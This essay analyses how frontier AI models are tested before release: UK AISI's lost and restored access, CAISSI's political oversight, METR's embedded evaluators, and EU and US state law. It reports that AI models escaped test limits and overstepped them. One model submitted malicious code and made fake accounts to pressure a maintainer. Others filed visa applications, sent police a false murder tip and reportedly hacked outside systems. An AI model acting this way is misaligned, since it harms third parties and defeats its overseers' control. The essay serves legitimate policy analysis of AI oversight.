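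Testing in sequence also leaves less time for the second tester. Suppose a developer finishes a model 28 days before its planned launch. If the American tests take 21 days, UK AISI has a week. If they take all 28, UK AISI has no time unless the developer postpones the launch. The second case is realistic because Executive Order 14409 lets the US government have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

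*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the loss of Mythos 5.1 raised fears in Britain that the US government alone would review frontier models. The British government has little reason to publicly criticise a company whose cooperation it needs, and its response was mild. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

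On 11 October, the Telegraph reported a reversal that let American developers again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the Trump administration (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the change restored access to models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also described the original decision as an order, whereas Politico had reported a request made only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The distinction matters because a company can legally refuse a request, although doing so was risky after the export controls of June.

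Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that UK AISI would keep testing models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" of access to the latest models, but added that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of ..." (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

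His caution was justified. Anthropic had broken no binding public promise, since its memorandum with Britain is voluntary. The Bletchley statement gave governments a role in testing models developed in their own countries, so it did little to help Britain test American models. According to Bloomberg, UK AISI was the best-funded government body that regularly tested frontier models, but it lost access despite its money and expertise. It regained access through diplomacy about two and a half weeks after the request became public. Another suspension could last longer, and a developer could impose one without a government request.

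UK AISI still published unwelcome findings after it lost access. On 23 October, AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had acted against real people outside the institute's hacking tests in July. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though this caused no real-world harm. The institute named the model and attributed the episode partly to the model's failure to respect its limits. But the institute was also explaining its own failure, because its test environment should have contained the model whatever it tried. The account is therefore good evidence that UK AISI will publish criticism of a company it depends on, although in this case silence would have damaged the institute too.

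### CAISSI's leadership, budget and chain of command

The American centre has no comparable problem with access to American models. Its weaknesses are its funding, its leadership and its place in the government. It receives $10 million a year, compared with around $80 million for its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, was filling in as director.

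A small budget affects the centre's independence as well as its output, because a centre that can't afford much staff or computing power probably relies more on developers for help with its tests. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It has an obvious interest in being on good terms with its tester, but Congress decides the centre's funding, so OpenAI can't buy a favourable report by lobbying for a bigger budget.

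The White House's role had been growing since the spring. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a story in The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

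Cairncross also runs the office that had asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI. Under the plan, he would help direct the American testers, while his office could influence when the British testers could start. He would be well placed to prevent an unwelcome second assessment of a model if he wanted to, but nobody has shown that he has done so.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An informal arrangement leaves it unclear to outsiders who can instruct the testers, which a published order would at least specify.

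Critics fear that political appointees could alter the centre's findings, or mute them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

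The testers might both gain influence over decisions inside the government and lose the freedom to tell the public what they found. The centre was always subject to political direction. The commerce secretary set its priorities in June 2025, and its renegotiated agreements with developers reflect his instructions. The move mainly brings the testers closer to the officials who decide which organisations get early access to a model.

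The evidence of political influence is stronger for the centre's publications than for its findings. Officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause its public reports, and by November it had stopped publishing its research. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to notice without reports to compare with other testers' work. People can check the optimistic reading, that the White House wants a stronger centre, by seeing whether it requests a larger budget and appoints a permanent director. When the Associated Press asked specific questions about CAISI, the White House replied with a statement on the president's other AI initiatives.

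### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators do not take orders from either government. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of them ongoing, employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

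On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators, which include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

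METR had worked with developers before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Two sets of publications that autumn show how much the terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes after its feedback.

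METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November under the new terms. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at the company, and it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It did so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

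So the public saw less of the evidence after METR's rights improved. The October reviewers had seen one document, while the embedded team had seen a great deal of confidential data and so had more to leave out. Readers of the November report know METR's conclusion and that much of the support for it is hidden, but they can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusion. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so its conclusion depends more on its own judgement.

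The new terms let METR disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, and Anthropic let that judgment stand. A company might find it harder to tolerate a conclusion that its latest product was unsafe, and METR has not yet published one about Anthropic under these terms.

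OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for understanding what happens inside models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

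| Testers | Access | Who can change or hold back a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, earlier terms | One internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact anything |
| METR at Anthropic, new terms | Close to that of staff, for six people | Anthropic can redact non-public information but not veto; METR can disclose the redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | An agreed scope for each organisation | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
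| UK AISI | Voluntary; the White House interrupted it in September 2026 | UK AISI selects what to publish and leaves out proprietary and sensitive material; its detailed terms with developers are secret |
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements with unpublished terms | Administration officials reportedly paused its public reports in June 2026 |

METR's new terms on publication are clearer than anything the public knows about the two governments' agreements. When UK AISI leaves a detail out of a report, readers usually can't tell whether the developer objected, the institute feared helping attackers, or someone thought it unimportant. METR can at least tell readers that the company removed something and whether it mattered.

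Public evaluators have other advantages. They can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, they answer to elected governments, and they have spent years attacking safeguards against misuse. METR's autumn reports concerned different dangers, such as AI speeding up its own development or acting against its developers' wishes. An embedded assessor who understands a company's research well may still not know how long its safeguards against biological misuse would withstand an expert attacker.

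*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before the six evaluators arrived, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would bar many people with such ties from auditing the company.

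The objection about authority is the most damaging. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss supervisors whose questions it dislikes, because their powers come from law. But the same objection applies to UK AISI and CAISI, which can't force a company to hand over an unreleased model. METR's published disagreement is some evidence that friendships with Anthropic staff have not stopped it from disagreeing publicly. Those ties could still influence which questions METR's staff ask or how they interpret ambiguous data, and readers can't check for that when so much of the evidence is hidden. Working on Anthropic's equipment is also in tension with the company's requirement that evaluators not depend on it operationally.

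### What the proposed remedies would fix

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets and applies the hacking standard. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as an outside check on the assessments. These centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. Government agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision.

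The plan borrows from FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. Cloud companies usually hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors. The research centres would be more independent than these assessors, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't rely on money from developers. The centres also have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, so the Federation considers the extra time and cost manageable.

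Outside assessors could catch technical mistakes but would do much less about political pressure. The Department of Defense would appoint and pay them, and the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking, is part of that department. The assessors could not force a developer to provide a model, and a slower process might discourage some developers from volunteering. If the assessors' reports stayed classified, the public would be no better informed.

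The Federation's second proposal would help more with that. NIST, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, would publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to covered models, based on what an organisation does rather than a list of favoured companies. That would address much of Protect Democracy's complaint about secret rules. If the criteria covered allied governments' testers, UK AISI would also have a firmer basis for access than a minister's lobbying, though a future administration could still rewrite the criteria.

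Public evaluators could also secure the right to disclose redactions, as METR has. UK AISI could state in each report whether a developer had asked it to remove anything and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. CAISI could list the evaluations it had completed, even when it withheld the results. These disclosures would take very little work and reveal no attack methods. They would be an effective safeguard against pressure from developers, who would have to accept the clause before testing began, but a weaker one against pressure from the White House, which could tell CAISI to drop the statement along with the report.

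In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that better auditors can solve the problem on their own. An auditor needs a settled standard to check a company against, and she argues that no such standard exists for the risk of people losing control of AI. Researchers can develop one only by arguing over evidence they can all see. Safeguards against misuse are somewhat easier to assess, since a tester can rerun an old attack and see whether it still works, but nobody has agreed how strong those safeguards must be either. Testers would help researchers work towards an answer if they published whatever details are safe to release once a flaw is fixed.

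Having several testers who answer to different people also offers some protection. The White House can stop CAISI from publishing, but it has no authority over what UK AISI publishes, and British ministers have none over METR. The tests of Claude Fable 5 also showed that different testers find different things. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let one team check another's results, provided both had access to the model. A single White House request put that access in doubt in September 2026.

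## 2025 and 2026: which parts of testing have become legal duties

As of December 2026, neither British law nor US federal law requires developers to give government evaluators unreleased models. The European Union has gone furthest in making testing compulsory. It requires developers to test their most capable models, and the European Commission can demand access to them. California requires large developers to publish how they assess risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. These laws mostly govern what companies assess and disclose. Repeated rounds in which government testers attack a model and the developer fixes the weaknesses, as happened in 2025, remain voluntary.

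### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It therefore binds American developers, while Britain can only ask them to cooperate. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

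Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Article 55 doesn't require an outside tester, so a company can do all this with its own staff.

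The Commission's power to evaluate models began a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation when the documents a developer has supplied are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the Act, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can then demand access by a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

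The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows access to the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. On paper, these powers exceed anything in the public British and American documents.

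But the Commission doesn't have to use this investigative power on every new model, and developers have no duty to submit a model and wait for approval.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission will probably need that flexibility, because the organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models, such as METR and Apollo Research, gained it through agreements with developers.

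The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring outside tests. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess each model's systemic risks before release. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

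The code treats 20 business days as a sign of adequate testing time for most risks, the same figure that Charnock and colleagues later proposed as a minimum. The developer appoints the evaluator, which doesn't have to be a government body. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

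### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, as with the similar promise made at Seoul.

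SB 53 gives legal force to promises that developers could previously break with no penalty beyond embarrassment. If a developer's framework commits it to particular tests before release and it skips them, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for these companies, and a developer can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework.

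Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include catastrophic harm that has happened, certain injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

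New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a normal reporting period of 72 hours, which is shorter than SB 53's. The much stronger version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted some failures of technical controls as reportable incidents even when nobody had been hurt. The amendments dropped the ban on release.

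Illinois has added a requirement for independent checks of what developers disclose, according to Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without trying to break a safeguard, so these checks would complement red-teaming but not replace it.

### Britain's missing bill

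In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. No such law has followed, and UK AISI still depends on agreements with developers for access to models before release.

In October 2026, according to Butcher, the government was planning a narrower measure. An amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure, such as power and water companies. It would not oblige AI developers to supply a model or repair a safeguard. In the same week, Narayan, the AI minister, was preparing to argue that developers could not be left to regulate themselves, which is hard to reconcile with an arrangement that lets them decide whether to be tested.

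### Proposals in Congress

Since 2024, Congress has considered establishing the US testing centre in law. That year, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have done this for the centre's predecessor, but the bill never passed. Such a law would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre, but would not by itself compel companies to take part.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part. Fines would start at $1 million a day. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

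That month Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws. If the final version is weak, Americans could have fewer binding protections than they do now, because it might replace California's disclosure rules with a power that the government seldom uses.

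The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day, Senator Mark Warner, who had proposed making the NSA's review compulsory, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to defeat the request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The president's opposition to regulation was another obstacle (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

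OpenAI supports a federal law. Lehane wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI and legally required independent audits and incident reports. He argues that states lack the classified knowledge and technical staff for this work, which is true of most of them. He also wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and a single set would save OpenAI money. He writes that democratic governments should make critical decisions about safety, but he doesn't say that a federal tester should be able to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

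### The September pact and the October demand

Instead of a law, the White House obtained another pledge. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
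2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The fourth layer improves on the White House commitments of 2023 because it makes named people inside the company responsible for acting on bad results. The third layer, like those commitments, doesn't require a government tester.

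The president called the pact morally binding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. By November the administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept their promises (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

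The administration's tone changed within ten days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody processed them, and the model had not broken into any system. One of the company's models had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

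The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. They told Axios that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The officials' statement cites no statute and sets no penalty or deadline in days. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, which probably means the accord, and officials cannot turn a voluntary agreement into law by calling it compulsory.

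Companies may well obey anyway. The government used export controls to stop Claude Fable 5 in June, and one of the force's co-chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. The commission might sue a developer that advertised its commitment to the accord and then ignored it. But the demand concerns things that models have already done, so it doesn't clearly cover a weakness that someone finds in a test.

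### A serious flaw one week before release

The difference matters in practice. Suppose CAISI is testing a model under a voluntary agreement and finds a universal jailbreak that gets reliable help with biological weapons. The developer, which is large enough for SB 53 to apply and has signed the EU code, plans to release the model in Europe and the United States in seven days. CAISI tells the developer, and nobody has yet used the jailbreak to do harm.

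| Rules | Who else must be told | Can anyone stop the release? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, in a report due around the release date | Yes, if the Commission finds an urgent risk and an apparent breach of the Act | Possibly a summary of the developer's report |
| California | Nobody in the state government | No, but the state may seek a penalty afterwards | A summary of the risk assessment and of outside evaluators' involvement |
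| US federal voluntary scheme | Nobody outside the government and the company | Not under the scheme itself | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |

In Europe, the jailbreak is not yet a "serious incident", because the Act's definition requires harm such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. CAISI has no duty to tell the Commission about it. The developer must deal with the flaw as part of its duty to reduce systemic risks, and under the code it must not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria. It must also describe its assessment in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time of release, so the Commission might not learn about the flaw until the day the model is released.

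If the Commission learned sooner, it could order interim measures that kept the model off the market. It would need evidence of urgent danger and an initial finding that the developer had broken the Act. It could more easily act against a developer that planned to launch without any repair than against one that had added a new classifier and disagreed with CAISI about whether the classifier was good enough. In the second case, the Commission would have to settle the technical argument within days, perhaps without having done its own tests of the model. Confidentiality rules would then limit what it could publish.

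Under California law, the jailbreak does not count as a critical safety incident. The developer must summarise its risk assessment when it releases the model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as those concerns permit. A reader might learn that CAISI took part and that the developer considered the remaining risk acceptable, without learning that CAISI had disagreed. If the developer's framework promised not to release a model with such a flaw, the attorney general could seek a penalty, but only after the release.

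Under the federal scheme, CAISI can share its finding with other agencies but cannot delay the launch. Executive Order 14409 wouldn't help, since the designation depends on hacking ability and this flaw concerns biology. The accord implies that the company's board committee should hear about the problem. If officials were alarmed enough, they could try export controls again, outside the testing scheme. The public would probably hear nothing from CAISI, whose reports stopped in June.

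The law is therefore weakest when testing is most useful, after someone has found a flaw but before anyone has exploited it. A duty to report failed safeguards before release, with a deadline of two or three days, would fill much of this gap. Lawmakers would need to define a serious failure carefully, because red-teamers constantly find minor jailbreaks and an agency could receive more reports than it can review.

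### The case for compulsion

Supporters of compulsory testing can point to companies that never joined the voluntary partnerships and others that joined but then withheld a model from testers. Meta has no announced agreement with CAISI and declined to sign the EU code. In Britain, most of the developers that promised access in 2023 were reportedly slow to provide it, and in September 2026 UK AISI temporarily lost early access to some new models.

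Companies that decline testing may also be the ones that most need it, because a developer with weak safeguards has more to fear from the results. Voluntary schemes can't require them to take part. Even among companies that signed the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found that the number each could be shown to have kept varied widely.

According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If this is right, the company had the information it needed but lacked a sufficient reason to act. An outside body with legal powers could have supplied that reason. Better management could have too, which is why the accord's board committees might help if directors take them seriously.

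### The case for voluntary work

The best evidence for voluntary testing comes from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers confidential details of their safeguards and fixed flaws that the testers found. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits this cooperation with concrete improvements to the company's systems. No regulator has yet shown comparable results from compulsory access to a frontier model.

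Defenders argue that engineers were this open because the testers could not punish them. If admitting a problem might lead to a fine of €300 million, a company's lawyers would want to review every document and sit in on every meeting. The company would answer the regulator's questions accurately but volunteer nothing. Under the EU's rules, the Commission must specify in its decision what access it wants, but officials can't easily ask for a prototype or internal test they don't know exists. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before demanding access, which may help, although the developer will know that fines could follow.

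A government that demanded a copy of a model's weights would give thieves another target. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. Inspecting the weights on the developer's own computers would largely avoid the added risk, and the EU's rules permit this.

The argument about trust is plausible, but its evidence comes from two companies that chose to cooperate and described the results themselves. They might have been just as open under a law requiring testing, particularly if openness brought faster approval. The 2025 work also took place while legislators in several countries were considering regulation, so it doesn't show how companies would behave if they were sure no law was coming.

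Legal duties can coexist with candid reporting, as they do in American aviation. Airlines and pilots work under strict safety law, but pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. An equivalent system for AI would require every developer whose models exceed a certain level of capability to supply each model, including a helpful-only version, a fixed number of days before release. It would also protect developers from fines for weaknesses that they promptly disclosed and repaired. Developers could continue to share classifier scores and prototypes, and hold weekly meetings, under voluntary agreements.

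A law like this would cover the companies that abstain from voluntary testing, and it would give those that already cooperate little reason to become more guarded. It would not settle who should be able to stop a release. That power would require an agreed standard for safeguards, which does not yet exist. OpenAI has helped to found the Appia Foundation, which aims to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. Developers would then help write the criteria they must meet, so a government that adopted those criteria would need its own testers to check that they were demanding enough.
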